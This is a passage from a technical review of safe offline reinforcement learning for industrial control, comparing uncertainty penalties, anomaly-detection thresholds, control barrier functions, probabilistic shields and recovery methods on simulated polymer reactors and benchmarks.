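Chan and colleagues then replaced both the trees and the autoencoder with one Gaussian process that predicts the return. For every action it gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the controller applies

$$a_k=\arg\max_a\Big[\mu(s_k,a)-\kappa\,\sigma(s_k,a)-\lambda_2\,\|a-a_{k-1}\|^2\Big].$$

Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are in units of return, so the multiplier $\kappa$ is a number of standard deviations. The standard deviation $\sigma$ was typically 4.3 on held-out records and approaches about 481 far from the data. With $\kappa=3$, the penalty is about 13 for a familiar action and more than 1,400 for a very unfamiliar one, large enough to outweigh the differences in predicted return.

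The process summarises the roughly 20,000 records with 500 representative points to keep the calculation fast. The researchers tested two kernels, the squared-exponential and the Matérn-5/2, which allows the return to vary less smoothly.

| Controller | Failed | Median return | Lowest return | Highest temperature | Start-up steps outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOFLON without penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 | 374.7 K | 45% |
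| HOFLON | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 | 363.6 K | 35% |
| Matérn, $\kappa=0$ | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 | 567.7 K | 80% |
| Matérn, $\kappa=3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 | 355.7 K | 7.5% |
| Squared-exponential, $\kappa=0$ | 15 of 15 | 4,267 | 3,703 | 359.6 K | 80% |
| Squared-exponential, $\kappa=3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,378 | 13,327 | 355.8 K | 48% |
| Recorded PI controllers | 4 of 100 | 11,017 | 5,752 | 360.3 K | 0% |

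The recorded start-ups had a mean return of 10,414, and the best reached 12,327. HOFLON and the Matérn version with $\kappa=3$ both beat the best recorded run in all 15 start-ups. The Matérn version's median return was only 0.5% above HOFLON's, so its main advantage is in the worst case.

In the 13 failed runs at $\kappa=0$, the controller set the coolant to its maximum of 400 K after a median of 10 hours, and the reactor ran away. This setting was so far from the data that $\mu$ reverted to the Gaussian process's default, the average recorded return, which was presumably higher than the predictions for familiar actions. The uncertainty was also at its maximum there, but with $\kappa=0$ it had no effect on the controller's choice.

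Even a small multiplier prevented this with the Matérn kernel. No start-up failed at $\kappa=0.5$, 1 or 2, although the median share of start-up steps outside the data was 42% at $\kappa=0.5$.

### Two kernels that fit the records equally well

The squared-exponential version needed much more caution. At $\kappa=0.25$, 12 of 15 start-ups failed. At $\kappa=1$, the coolant temperature kept changing by about 4 K per step long after the start-up. For $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 2, the plant typically stayed outside the range of the data from hour 20 onward.

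An engineer would have had no warning from the held-out records. The two versions explained 97.8% and 97.9% of the variation in held-out returns, and both versions' 95% intervals contained 94% of those returns. Their predictions differed only away from the data, where the kernel settings determine both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The researchers also chose the representative points and trained the model differently in each version, so the kernel may not be the only cause.

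With $\kappa=3$, the squared-exponential version completed every start-up but settled 2.0 K above the target temperature. It used less initiator than the PI controllers, 1.32 kg/h against their 1.77, and compensated by running the reactor hotter. A 2 K offset lowers the reward at each step by only about 1%. A PI controller would correct a lasting offset through the accumulated error, but the researchers had removed that input from the Gaussian-process critics. The accumulated error stays constant during much of the start-up in the recorded data but keeps growing under the new controller, so its values would have been unfamiliar to the critics.

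Chan and colleagues also tried adding HOFLON's autoencoder to the squared-exponential critic at $\kappa=0$. All 15 start-ups then ended in thermal runaway, whereas without the autoencoder the reactor had merely settled with too little polymer. The plant had reached states where the critic gave every action the same value, so the choice of action depended only on the autoencoder. Its reconstruction errors for states outside the data did not indicate which action was safe.

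### What three standard deviations promise

If the Gaussian process is well calibrated, the expected return of a given action exceeds $\mu-3\sigma$ with probability $\Phi(3)=99.87\%$. Chan and colleagues stress that this holds for one action chosen in advance. The solvers compare several hundred actions and pick the one with the highest score, which favours actions whose return the model overestimates. For 300 independent estimates, the probability that all the bounds hold would be 67%. Estimates for similar actions are related, so the true value is probably higher than 67%, but still below 99.87%.

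The confidence level also doesn't extend to a whole start-up of 200 steps. Chan and colleagues derive a bound for that case,

$$V_\pi\ \ge\ V_\beta-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,2\kappa\sigma+\delta\,]}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V_\pi$ and $V_\beta$ are the expected returns of the new controller and the old practice, and $\delta$ is the penalty on changing the action. The average is over the old controllers' actions in the states that the new controller visits. With $\kappa=3$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=4.3$, the new controller could lose 258 return units, about half the value of holding the reactor exactly at its targets. Even this requires the model's bounds to hold in every state the plant visits, and the researchers describe the result as a heuristic justification and not a guarantee.

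Uniform bounds hold for all inputs at once, so they remain valid after a search for the best action. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) gives one for a fast approximate Gaussian process. Such bounds need additional knowledge. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a common version requires a known limit on the true function's complexity, and an invalid bound can lead to safety violations. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) notes that engineers have instead multiplied the standard deviation by a constant, and $\kappa$ is such a constant.

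The experiments also leave much uncertain. Zero failures in 15 independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. All the runs used the same simulator and starting state, with no disturbances, and the researchers chose $\kappa=3$ on the same noise sequences they used for the final results.

### Setting a threshold without bad examples

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the choice of an alarm threshold as a trade-off between flagging familiar inputs and missing unfamiliar ones, and assumes that samples of both are available. A plant has only familiar samples, so engineers can estimate how often a threshold will cause false alarms, but not how many real departures it will miss.

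The usual solution is to set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on normal data. With the 99th percentile and a decision every five minutes, as in the server rooms of Zhan and colleagues, a detector raises about three false alarms a day. Over a year that makes more than 1,000, perhaps for a single real departure, and operators would soon stop responding. To reduce them to one a month, the threshold must be near the 99.99th percentile. Estimating that takes well over 10,000 normal steps, and Chan and colleagues had held out 1,000. (A penalty during training can use a much lower threshold because it isn't an alarm. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, leaves only the most familiar 30% of the records unpenalised.)

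A strict threshold delays the alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault. The detectors were fitted to 30 normal flights, and every threshold was set from normal data. The detector that best distinguished faulty steps from normal ones compared each new state with the predictions of several dynamics models. It scored a faulty step above a normal one 87% of the time. But its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and it took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, counting runs with no alarm as 334 steps. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings ranked the steps correctly 84% of the time but needed only 49 steps to raise an alarm.

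Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, the best detector had to flag 38% of the normal ones. Small faults were harder to detect. When the researchers distorted the lander's motion only slightly, the same detector flagged 70% of normal steps, compared with 17% for a strong distortion.

Detection is also harder during a start-up because normal operation changes over time. In the same tests, one detector gave higher scores late in a flight even when nothing was wrong, which made it look much better than it was. A reactor two hours into a start-up differs from one that has settled, so a single threshold may be too strict in one phase and too loose in the other.

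Durkin and colleagues propose shadow trials, in which the new controller logs its proposals while the existing one keeps running the plant. Engineers could then see how often a threshold for suspicious proposals would have raised an alarm. Because the old controller would still be running the plant, the trial wouldn't show the states that the new one would reach. Durkin and colleagues call finding reliable thresholds an open research problem.

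### Faults that leave the readings normal

A detector can only score what the plant measures. In the Industrial Benchmark, for example, the hidden variables behind fatigue can grow while the visible readings look normal. The simulated polymer reactor avoids this problem because its controllers receive all five state variables, including the concentration of radicals, which a real plant might not measure.

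Sometimes every reading is normal and only the relationship between readings has changed. Mittag and colleagues simulated a slow sensor by replacing each reading with an earlier one. The old readings were all familiar, so detectors based on density had nothing unusual to detect. The best detector ranked a faulty step as more unusual than a normal one only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a fault changed only the effect of the main engine, the figure was 64%.

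A fouled cooling jacket changes how temperatures respond to the policy's actions, even while the temperatures and actions stay within the range of the recorded data. During that time, an autoencoder or critic that checks a proposed action beforehand would not flag the action. To detect the fault before temperatures leave that range, a detector has to compare the next temperature with a prediction, so it can warn only after the action has taken effect.

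### Time to act on an alarm

Requiring several unfamiliar readings in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection. For example, a tank has a limit of 70 °C and recorded temperatures of up to 62 °C, and its detector monitors only the temperature. The tank is now at 62 °C and warming by 3 °C per minute. The first unfamiliar reading comes after one minute, at 65 °C, when full cooling would still limit the peak to 68 °C. The second comes a minute later, at 68 °C, when the tank will reach 71 °C even with full cooling. A detector that waits for the second reading therefore raises the alarm too late.

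A penalty such as $\kappa\sigma$ does not by itself alert anyone, because the controller always applies the action with the highest score, even if every available action is unfamiliar. In the squared-exponential version with $\kappa=0$, the scores became so nearly equal that the controller mostly repeated its previous action. Chan and colleagues suggest also showing $\sigma$ to a supervisor as a sign of poorly supported actions. Acting on that warning requires a fallback that works in the state the plant has already reached, and there may be no records of the old controller operating there either.

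## Limiting actions and returning to the recorded region

A detector can show that a plant is leaving the recorded region, but it doesn't determine the next action. Some methods change or block the policy's actions while the plant is still inside the region, to keep it from leaving. Others are designed to return the plant after it has left, which is harder because the records don't cover the states it is then in.

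### Rescaling actions to fit fixed bounds

The simplest way to prevent departure is to build the bounds into the policy. Najib and colleagues do this for their dataset of random actions, in which velocity, gain and shift all stay between 30 and 70. At each step they calculate the smallest and largest actions, $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$, that keep the next value of a steering variable within its bounds. They then rescale the network's output $\pi(s)$ from the full range $[a_{\text{low}},a_{\text{high}}]$ to this smaller one:

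$$\pi_{\text{constr}}(s)=a_{\min}+(a_{\max}-a_{\min})\,\frac{\pi(s)-a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}}-a_{\text{low}}}.$$

Suppose gain is at 65 and its upper bound is 70. Actions run from −1 to 1, and an action $a$ moves gain to $65+10a$, so $a$ can't exceed 0.5. One step can't reach the lower bound, so the permitted range is [−1, 0.5]. Rescaling the policy's output linearly to this range changes 1 to 0.5, which moves gain to 70. It also changes 0 to −0.25, which lowers gain by 2.5 even though leaving it at 65 would have been within the bounds.

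The network has to output 1/3 to hold gain at 65 and 1 to hold it at 70. A policy can learn this if the rescaling is in place during training, but adding the rescaling to a finished policy would change harmless actions near the bounds. Clipping the output at 0.5 would not change the neutral action, but every output above 0.5 would then have the same effect, so gradient-based training would have no gradient to distinguish them.

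This limit doesn't depend on a learned model, because the experimenters know that gain changes by ten times the action. Najib and colleagues say the method applies only where actions affect the bounded variables in a known linear way. Setpoints and valve positions often meet this condition, but temperatures and pressures usually don't. On the Industrial Benchmark, the rule doesn't bound fatigue or consumption, since they respond to the steering variables through delays and hidden variables. It also lets the policy enter any gaps that the five recorded runs left inside the bounds.

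Checking only the next state is not enough when a variable has momentum. If the tank is at 66 °C and warming by 3 °C per minute, a one-step rule would allow the policy to wait a minute before cooling, but by then it would be too late to keep the tank below its 70 °C limit.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function takes the later steps into account. It gives every state a number $b(s)$, which is zero or positive in the states where the plant should remain and negative elsewhere. (The sign is the opposite of the violation function $h$.) Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot s=f(s)+G(s)\,a$, so that the action enters linearly. A safety filter then permits an action only if

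$$\nabla b(s)^\top\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big)\ \ge\ -\kappa\,b(s),$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $b$ changes. The condition lets $b$ fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, $b$ stays above $b(s_0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$ and never becomes negative. Among the permitted actions, the filter applies the one closest to the policy's proposal, which a standard solver can find at every step.

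For a heater that sets the tank's rate of warming directly, $b=70-T$ works. With $\kappa=0.5$ per minute, the tank may warm by at most 2 °C per minute at 66 °C and by 0.5 °C per minute at 69 °C. At 66 °C, the filter reduces a proposed rate of 3 °C per minute to 2 and leaves a proposed rate of 1 unchanged.

The same function, $70-T$, fails for the tank whose cooling takes time to act. When that tank is at 66 °C and warming by 4 °C per minute, the function equals 4, although no action can prevent a violation. A valid function also has to subtract the further rise that full cooling can't prevent. For whole-number rates $v$ of 1 or more, this gives $70-T-v(v-1)/2$, which is −2 for this tank and 1 for the one warming by 3 °C per minute. These values are $-V_h^*$, the worst future violation with its sign reversed. Finding a barrier function that covers every feasible state is therefore as hard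 as finding the feasible region.

### Learning a barrier from labelled states

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train a network to represent $b$ from records in which every state has a safe or unsafe label. The training loss pushes $b$ above zero at safe states and below zero at unsafe ones, and it rewards agreement with the barrier condition on recorded transitions. Another term, modelled on CQL, makes the function cautious outside the data. At each safe state the method draws random actions $v$, uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next states $s'_v$, and lowers

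$$\tau\ln\sum_{v}\exp\!\big(b(s'_v)/\tau\big).$$

This is a smooth approximation of the maximum of $b$ over the predicted states, and $\tau$ controls the smoothness. The other terms keep $b$ high at recorded safe states, so $b$ decreases mainly at unrecorded states.

The method needs examples of unsafe states, which a plant that has stayed within its limits can't supply. For a task in which an agent steers around a circular obstacle, Tabbara and Sibai collected 2,000 runs, some safe and some unsafe, while gradually enlarging the obstacle from almost nothing to a radius of 5.

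iDBF, which Castañeda and colleagues published in 2023, needs only safe runs. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions and then draws random actions at the recorded states. If the imitation policy considers an action too unlikely, iDBF labels the predicted next state as unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai compared the filters on two simulated robots with speed limits. They paired each filter with five policies, and the table gives the averages. A cost below 1 counts as safe.

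| Filter | Swimmer cost | Swimmer reward | Hopper cost | Hopper reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Barrier without the cautious term | 2.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Barrier with the cautious term | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| iDBF | 5.10 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.35 |

The cautious version reduced the average cost on both robots with little loss of reward, although on each robot one of the five policies still had a cost above 1. iDBF, the only filter in the comparison designed for records of only safe behaviour, was the least reliable and roughly tripled the cost. On the obstacle task, the states it had labelled as unsafe overlapped with safe states from neighbouring runs, and with one conventional controller the agent collided in every run. Its results depend heavily on the threshold for treating an action as unlikely, so better tuning might have helped.

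Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee. The filter checks each action with a dynamics model fitted to the same records as the barrier, so an error in that model can cause the filter to approve the wrong action.

### A barrier from a known limit

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, use a known limit instead of labels. Engineers supply a function $\ell(s)$ that gives the margin to the limit, such as $70-T$. For each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, training moves $b(s)$ towards

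$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),\,b(s')\}.$$

This is the feasible Bellman update with the signs reversed and without the search over actions. To compensate, the regression gives more weight to transitions that turned out safer than $b$ predicted. The result approximates the best recorded action in each state instead of the average one, and the method never has to evaluate an unrecorded action during training. It uses a separate dynamics model only when the filter checks actions during operation.

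In one test, a simulated vehicle moved at constant speed near a round obstacle. A policy that imitated the data was safe in 49% of episodes. V-OCBF's filter raised this to 98.3%, compared with 93.6% for Tabbara and Sibai's cautious barrier. With the true dynamics, V-OCBF's filter reached 99.5%. When Tayal and colleagues gave the dynamics model only a quarter of its usual training, the model's error tripled, but 96.3% of episodes were still safe.

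The filter therefore worked with a moderately inaccurate model, but the data were unusually favourable. The 1,500 training runs started all over the vehicle's space and used random steering, so neither the barrier nor the model had to extrapolate far. In the tank whose records stop at 62 °C, $\ell$ is at least 8 in every record, so the training targets lead to a $b$ of at least 8 at every recorded state. The boundary where $b$ reaches zero lies entirely outside the data, and its location depends on how the network extrapolates.

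Tayal and colleagues prove that the plant stays in the safe set from one step to the next if both the barrier and the dynamics are exact. They acknowledge that errors in either can break this guarantee. When a plant's records cover only safe operation, engineers set the limit, but everything used to predict how the plant approaches it comes from those narrow records.

### Convex action correction

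Another approach adjusts actions to reduce a predicted cost. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tested it on a version of the polymer reactor. They train a network $\hat c(s,a)$ to predict the sum of the absolute errors in polymer concentration and temperature. At each control step, they correct the policy's action by

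$$a\ \leftarrow\ a-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Constraints on the network's weights make $\hat c$ convex in the action, so it has no false valleys in which a correction could get stuck. The network can still depend on the state in any way.

The tests covered a start-up and two changes of product grade, one that raises the temperature from 350 to 355 K and one that lowers it again. The scores are means, scaled so that the worst recorded run gets 0 and the best gets 100.

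| Policy | Start-up | Change to 355 K | Change to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the imitation policy but made little difference to IQL's averages, though it raised IQL's worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1. The imitation policy improved through faster, more aggressive control, with some overshoot, so its gain is better evidence of performance than of safety.

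The cost also measures distance from the target, not from danger. A reactor at 350 K that is 30 kg/m³ short of polymer has a cost of 30, while one at 360 K that is only 10 kg/m³ short has a cost of 20. The correction therefore favours the hotter state, even though Durkin and colleagues put the onset of thermal runaway at about 365 K. They note that the cost could include limits on temperature or pressure, but the experiments didn't test this.

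Convexity guarantees that a small enough step lowers the predicted cost, but not that it lowers the real cost. On the change to 350 K, an ordinary network predicted the cost with a mean error of 0.47, compared with 2.20 for the convex network. Yet the convex network gave steadier control, and the two networks often gave opposite predictions about whether warmer or colder coolant would reduce the cost. Both were trained on the same closed-loop records, in which the effect of the coolant is hard to separate from the controllers' responses.

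### Shields that count the records

A shield removes risky actions from those a policy may choose. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield for systems with a finite number of states. They assume that engineers know which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is.

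The method estimates every transition probability from the records and puts an interval around it with half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the records contain that action in that state, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. It then calculates the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst values within all the intervals and the best actions afterwards. The shield permits an action only if this probability is above $1-\theta$.

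For a system with 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 90%, $\delta$ is 0.0001. The confidence interval for an action with 100 records has a half-width of 0.22. Even if the action never led to an unsafe state in those records, its risk could be as high as 22%, so a shield with $\theta=0.2$ blocks it. If the only danger is in the next step, the shield permits the action after 124 records without an unsafe outcome.

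The theorem establishes, at the chosen confidence level, that every permitted action meets the threshold in the real system. The shield represents the uncertainty from missing data better than a neural network does, because an action with no records gets an interval that covers almost every probability. But the shield accounts only for outcomes that engineers have listed as possible. If nobody lists a runaway as a possible result of warm coolant, the shield doesn't protect against that risk, however wide its intervals are.

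The shield also does not account for risks the policy has already taken. At $\theta=0.2$, it would allow an action with a 19% chance of failure at every step, as long as a safe course exists after each success. The chance of ten such actions all succeeding is only 12%.

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with SPIBB, a method for safe policy improvement. When an action has few records, the new policy gives it the same probability as the old policy did. Among the other actions, the new policy maximises the estimated reward. With high probability, the new policy is at most a stated amount worse than the old one. In the shielded version, this guarantee compares the new policy with the old policy after the shield has removed the actions it blocks. A tight bound needs a great many records of every action, but in the experiments an action had enough records once it exceeded a threshold,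 which ranged from 3 to 7.

The largest of the four tests was a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. In 1,000 repetitions at each dataset size, the worst 1% of the shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but failed to reach the goal. In all four tests, at least half of the old policy's behaviour was random, so the data were far more varied than a plant would produce.

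The number of state-action combinations is another obstacle. Dividing each of the polymer reactor's five state variables into 20 intervals gives 3.2 million states. With ten settings for each of the two actions, there are 320 million combinations, and the 20,000 recorded transitions can cover at most one in 16,000. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield and the policy together as new data arrive, but this requires a plant where learning is allowed to continue during operation.

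### When no action passes the check

Each of these limits can leave the policy without a permitted action. For example, if velocity is 72, its upper bound is 70, and it can change by at most one unit per step, no single step can bring it back within the bound. The range in the rescaling formula is then empty. Tayal and colleagues let their filter break the barrier condition at a high penalty, while Galesloot and colleagues select the action closest to the threshold and others nearly as close.

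In theory, a barrier function can also move the plant back towards the safe set. Where $b$ is negative, the barrier condition requires actions that make $b$ rise, if such actions exist. A learned barrier can do this only if its slope and the dynamics model are both accurate outside the region the data covers.

### Climbing towards denser data

A recovery policy can aim for familiar states directly. One way is to estimate the density $\hat p(s)$ of the recorded states and choose the action whose predicted next state has the highest density:

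$$a=\arg\max_a\ \hat p\big(f_\phi(s,a)\big).$$

In the example of two plants with the same records, the data are densest around a deviation of zero, so the target is clear, but the action needed to reach it is not. The smallest linear model that fits the records is about $x'=0.34x-0.23u$, which has the wrong sign for the effect of $u$. Under this model, $u\approx14.3$ would return a plant from a deviation of 10 °C to zero. On the real plants, that action raises the deviation to 26 °C in one and 16 °C in the other. The recorded controller would have reduced it to 5 °C in both.

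Maximising the density of the next state also ignores what happens afterwards. Tabbara and Sibai describe Lyapunov density models, which address this by combining a density estimate with a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from a goal for which there is always an action that reduces the distance. These models are also learned from data, so they still require knowledge of how the plant responds.

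### SCAS

SCAS trains a policy to return to good recorded states. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, take a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ and add a little random noise to $s$, which gives an altered state $\hat s$. They then train the policy to choose an action at $\hat s$ that leads to the recorded next state $s'$, according to a learned dynamics model. The training loss includes

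$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{\alpha\,(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\|f_\phi(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of a state. With $\alpha=5$, a transition that raises the value by 0.2 counts 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. The policy therefore learns to return to states with good prospects instead of to any recorded state.

Two earlier methods, SDC and OSR, also train policies on altered states. SDC matches predicted next states to recorded ones, and OSR uses a model that infers which action connects two states. Neither favours high-value states, and both also need CQL to control overestimated actions. Mao and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case with a finite number of states, their own term restricts the policy to recorded actions in familiar states.

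Across 12 datasets of simulated walking and running robots, SCAS averaged a score of 67.5, compared with 59.6 for SDC and 50.6 for OSR. Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 states under each trained policy on one running robot. CQL and TD3+BC often reached unfamiliar states with very low values, while SCAS stayed almost entirely among recorded states.

Mao and colleagues also disturbed the robots during operation by adding random noise with a magnitude of 0.5 to their actions for a varying number of steps. SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance and lost less of its performance. This is good evidence that SCAS is robust to brief disturbances, but it is unclear how far the robots were from the data during recovery.

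The training noise had a standard deviation of 0.003, on states scaled to a standard deviation of 1, which is far smaller than the disturbances a plant might face. For the invented reactor, with temperatures spread evenly between 340 and 344 K, the noise would be about 0.0035 K. SCAS would therefore train the policy at 344.0035 K but not at 350 or 370 K. The robots' recovery from larger disturbances probably depended on wide coverage in the data, or on how the policy network extrapolated. More noise would train the policy further from the recorded states, but the dynamics model would then have to predict the return from states where it has no data.

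### Whether the records show a way back

These recovery methods assume that we know which actions return the system to the recorded region. Some records support this assumption near the edge of the data. If a controller often cooled the reactor from 344 to 342 K, a model can learn how that cooling lowers the temperature, and the same action may also help at 345 K. But the records contain no return from 370 K, where the reaction releases heat much faster.

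Najib and colleagues' bounded dataset contains no examples of a return from outside the bounds. This hardly matters for gain, because its equation is known and one full downward step takes it from 80 to 70. But the dataset has no record of what happens to fatigue and consumption during that step.

Returning to familiar states can also require unfamiliar actions. If a new raw material doubles the invented reactor's heat release, holding the tank at 344 K requires coolant at about 328 K, which is colder than any in the records. A recovery policy limited to recorded actions therefore can't return this tank to familiar states.

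Some departures from the recorded region cannot be reversed, as with the tank that is warming by 4 °C per minute at 66 °C. A recovery method has to start while the plant is still in the feasible region, even if it has already left the recorded one.

### Conventional controllers and shutdown

Handing control to a conventional controller avoids some of these problems, because a formula such as a PI controller's defines a response to any deviation. In the unstable plant $x'=1.2x+u$, for example, a network trained to imitate the recorded rule can lose control at deviations that the rule itself still corrects.

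This holds only while the equipment can deliver the action. If $u$ is limited to ±5, a deviation of 24 °C still shrinks under the strongest action, but one of 26 °C grows under any controller. An alarm therefore has to trigger the handover before the deviation reaches 25 °C. The controller that takes over also needs a sensible starting value for its accumulated error. If it has accumulated errors while the learned policy ran the plant, its first action may be extreme.

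A conventional controller is available as a fallback where it is still installed and its sensors and actuators work, as in a plant that tests a learned policy alongside existing control. Its past success is evidence only that it works in conditions it has already handled. Durkin and colleagues note that aggressive PI settings can make the polymer reactor run away during start-up. SPIBB falls back on the old policy wherever data are scarce, so it also depends on that policy being safe, as Galesloot and colleagues stress.

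Shutdown requires a safe resting state and enough time to reach it. In the polymer reactor, stopping the initiator feed eventually stops the reaction, but the initiator already in the tank remains active. With solvent and monomer still flowing at 180 kg/h through a tank that holds 1,000 kg, about 84% of that initiator is left after an hour. Stopping those flows too would keep the initiator in the tank even longer. In a server room, switching off the cooling units would increase the danger because the servers would keep producing heat. A safe shutdown there means reducing the load or stopping the servers, and the cooling policy controls neither.

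## Enlarging the data through repeated deployment

Engineers can also collect the records they lack. They train a policy on the existing data, run it on the plant, add the new records and train again.

New records can fill gaps within a range that engineers already know to be safe, such as settings that the old controller never used. This requires a policy that varies its behaviour without leaving that range. New records can also extend the range, for example from 62 °C towards a limit of 70 °C, but then engineers need some reason to believe that the next step is safe before the plant takes it.

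### Ten policies in each round

Najib and colleagues designed an algorithm for repeated deployment and tested it on the Industrial Benchmark. In each round, the algorithm fits a dynamics model and a reward model to all the records so far, then trains ten policies inside those models. Each policy runs for 200 steps on the simulated plant. The ten runs add 2,000 transitions per round, twice as many as the first experiment started with.

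Training maximises the predicted reward, minus a safety penalty where the method uses one, plus a diversity term

$$\alpha_d\,\min_{i\neq j}\ \frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|s_{i,t}-s_{j,t}\big\|,$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the state that policy $i$ reaches at step $t$ of a simulated run of $H$ steps. All runs start from the same state, so the sum measures how far two policies drive the plant apart. The weight $\alpha_d$ was 0.15, or 0 for comparison.

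The term uses the smallest distance between any two policies because the average distance can be high even when most of the policies are identical. If eight of nine policies behave identically and the ninth is 9 units from each of them, the average over all 36 pairs is 2, although the group contains only two kinds of behaviour. The smallest distance is 0, and it rises only when the two most similar policies become more different.

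The diversity term excludes one of the ten policies, which is therefore trained only for reward and safety. All ten collect data, but Najib and colleagues evaluate only this one. The published costs therefore omit the other nine, which produce 90% of the new records. A plant owner would also have to pay for running those nine.

Without such a term, new data may add little. Ni and colleagues warn that further training through interaction can narrow a policy's range of actions, although the evidence they cite comes from foundation models, not plants.

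### Results of both experiments

The first experiment starts from the random actions whose states stay between 30 and 70 and builds those bounds into every policy. The second starts from the technician-like controller and uses the penalty on unlikely actions. The table gives average costs with standard errors.

| Round | Fixed bounds, no diversity | Fixed bounds, diversity | Unlikely actions penalised, no diversity | Unlikely actions penalised, diversity |
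|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| 1 | 203.5 ± 2.6 | 204.3 ± 2.4 | 199.8 ± 3.4 | 198.7 ± 3.5 |
| 2 | 194.0 ± 4.5 | 190.6 ± 1.0 | 197.4 ± 3.8 | 197.0 ± 1.6 |
| 3 | 189.2 ± 2.0 | 186.5 ± 1.5 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |
| 4 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 | | |

Round 1 policies learn only from the initial data, so any benefit from new records appears in the later rounds. With fixed bounds, those rounds cut the cost by another 14.6 without diversity and 21.6 with it. In the second experiment, they cut it by only 3.0 and 4.7 respectively, which is within the noise.

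The evidence for the diversity term itself is weaker. Its final advantage with fixed bounds is 6.2, or about 1.3 standard errors. In the second experiment the advantage is 2.8, and the standard error without diversity is 15.2. The spread is smaller with diversity, which Najib and colleagues take as a sign of robustness, but one bad run could account for the difference. They report three repetitions in their text and six in their table, and either number is small.

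With fixed bounds, diversity also brought the models' predicted costs closer to the real ones. This is plausible because running a policy on the plant exposes actions whose costs the model underestimates. However, the plant has to carry out these actions before the model can be corrected.

Even after four rounds, the first experiment provides no information about behaviour outside the bounds, because no policy could cross them. But the new policies can fill gaps in the data within the bounds. Random actions typically moved velocity by only about 8 units in 200 steps, whereas a policy that keeps pushing in one direction covers the permitted 40 units in 40 steps.

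### A permitted zone that widens

In the second experiment, the limit on the policy changes from round to round. The penalty applies to actions that are unlikely under a normal distribution fitted to the records, which now include actions taken by the new policies.

Suppose that in one state, 1,000 recorded actions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the largest action without a penalty is 0.24. If the model predicts more reward for larger actions, the new policies will choose 0.24 in this state. After 2,000 such actions are added to the records, the fitted mean and standard deviation are both 0.16, and the largest action without a penalty rises to 0.35. Two more rounds raise it to 0.41 and then 0.47. For the benchmark's gain variable, this nearly doubles the largest change without a penalty, from 2.4 to 4.7 units per step.

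If the policies instead split evenly between the two ends of the zone, it widens in both directions, from ±0.24 to ±0.26 after one round. Najib and colleagues note this effect and expect the influence of the safety criterion to decrease over the rounds as the data become more diverse.

The zone depends only on which actions the records contain, regardless of their results. If an action of 0.35 set off an alarm, its record would widen the zone as much as the record of a harmless action. But because the zone widens gradually, engineers can inspect each round's results before they approve the next.

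*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) instead bases the relaxation on measured results. Its method, DEPSUE, deploys a policy a few times and loosens the restriction on new actions only if earlier policies exceeded a safety threshold by a clear margin. This suits recommender systems, where good results over a month can offset a few bad suggestions. It does not suit a reactor, because staying well below a limit one month does not make it safe to exceed that limit the next.

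### Safe Bayesian optimisation

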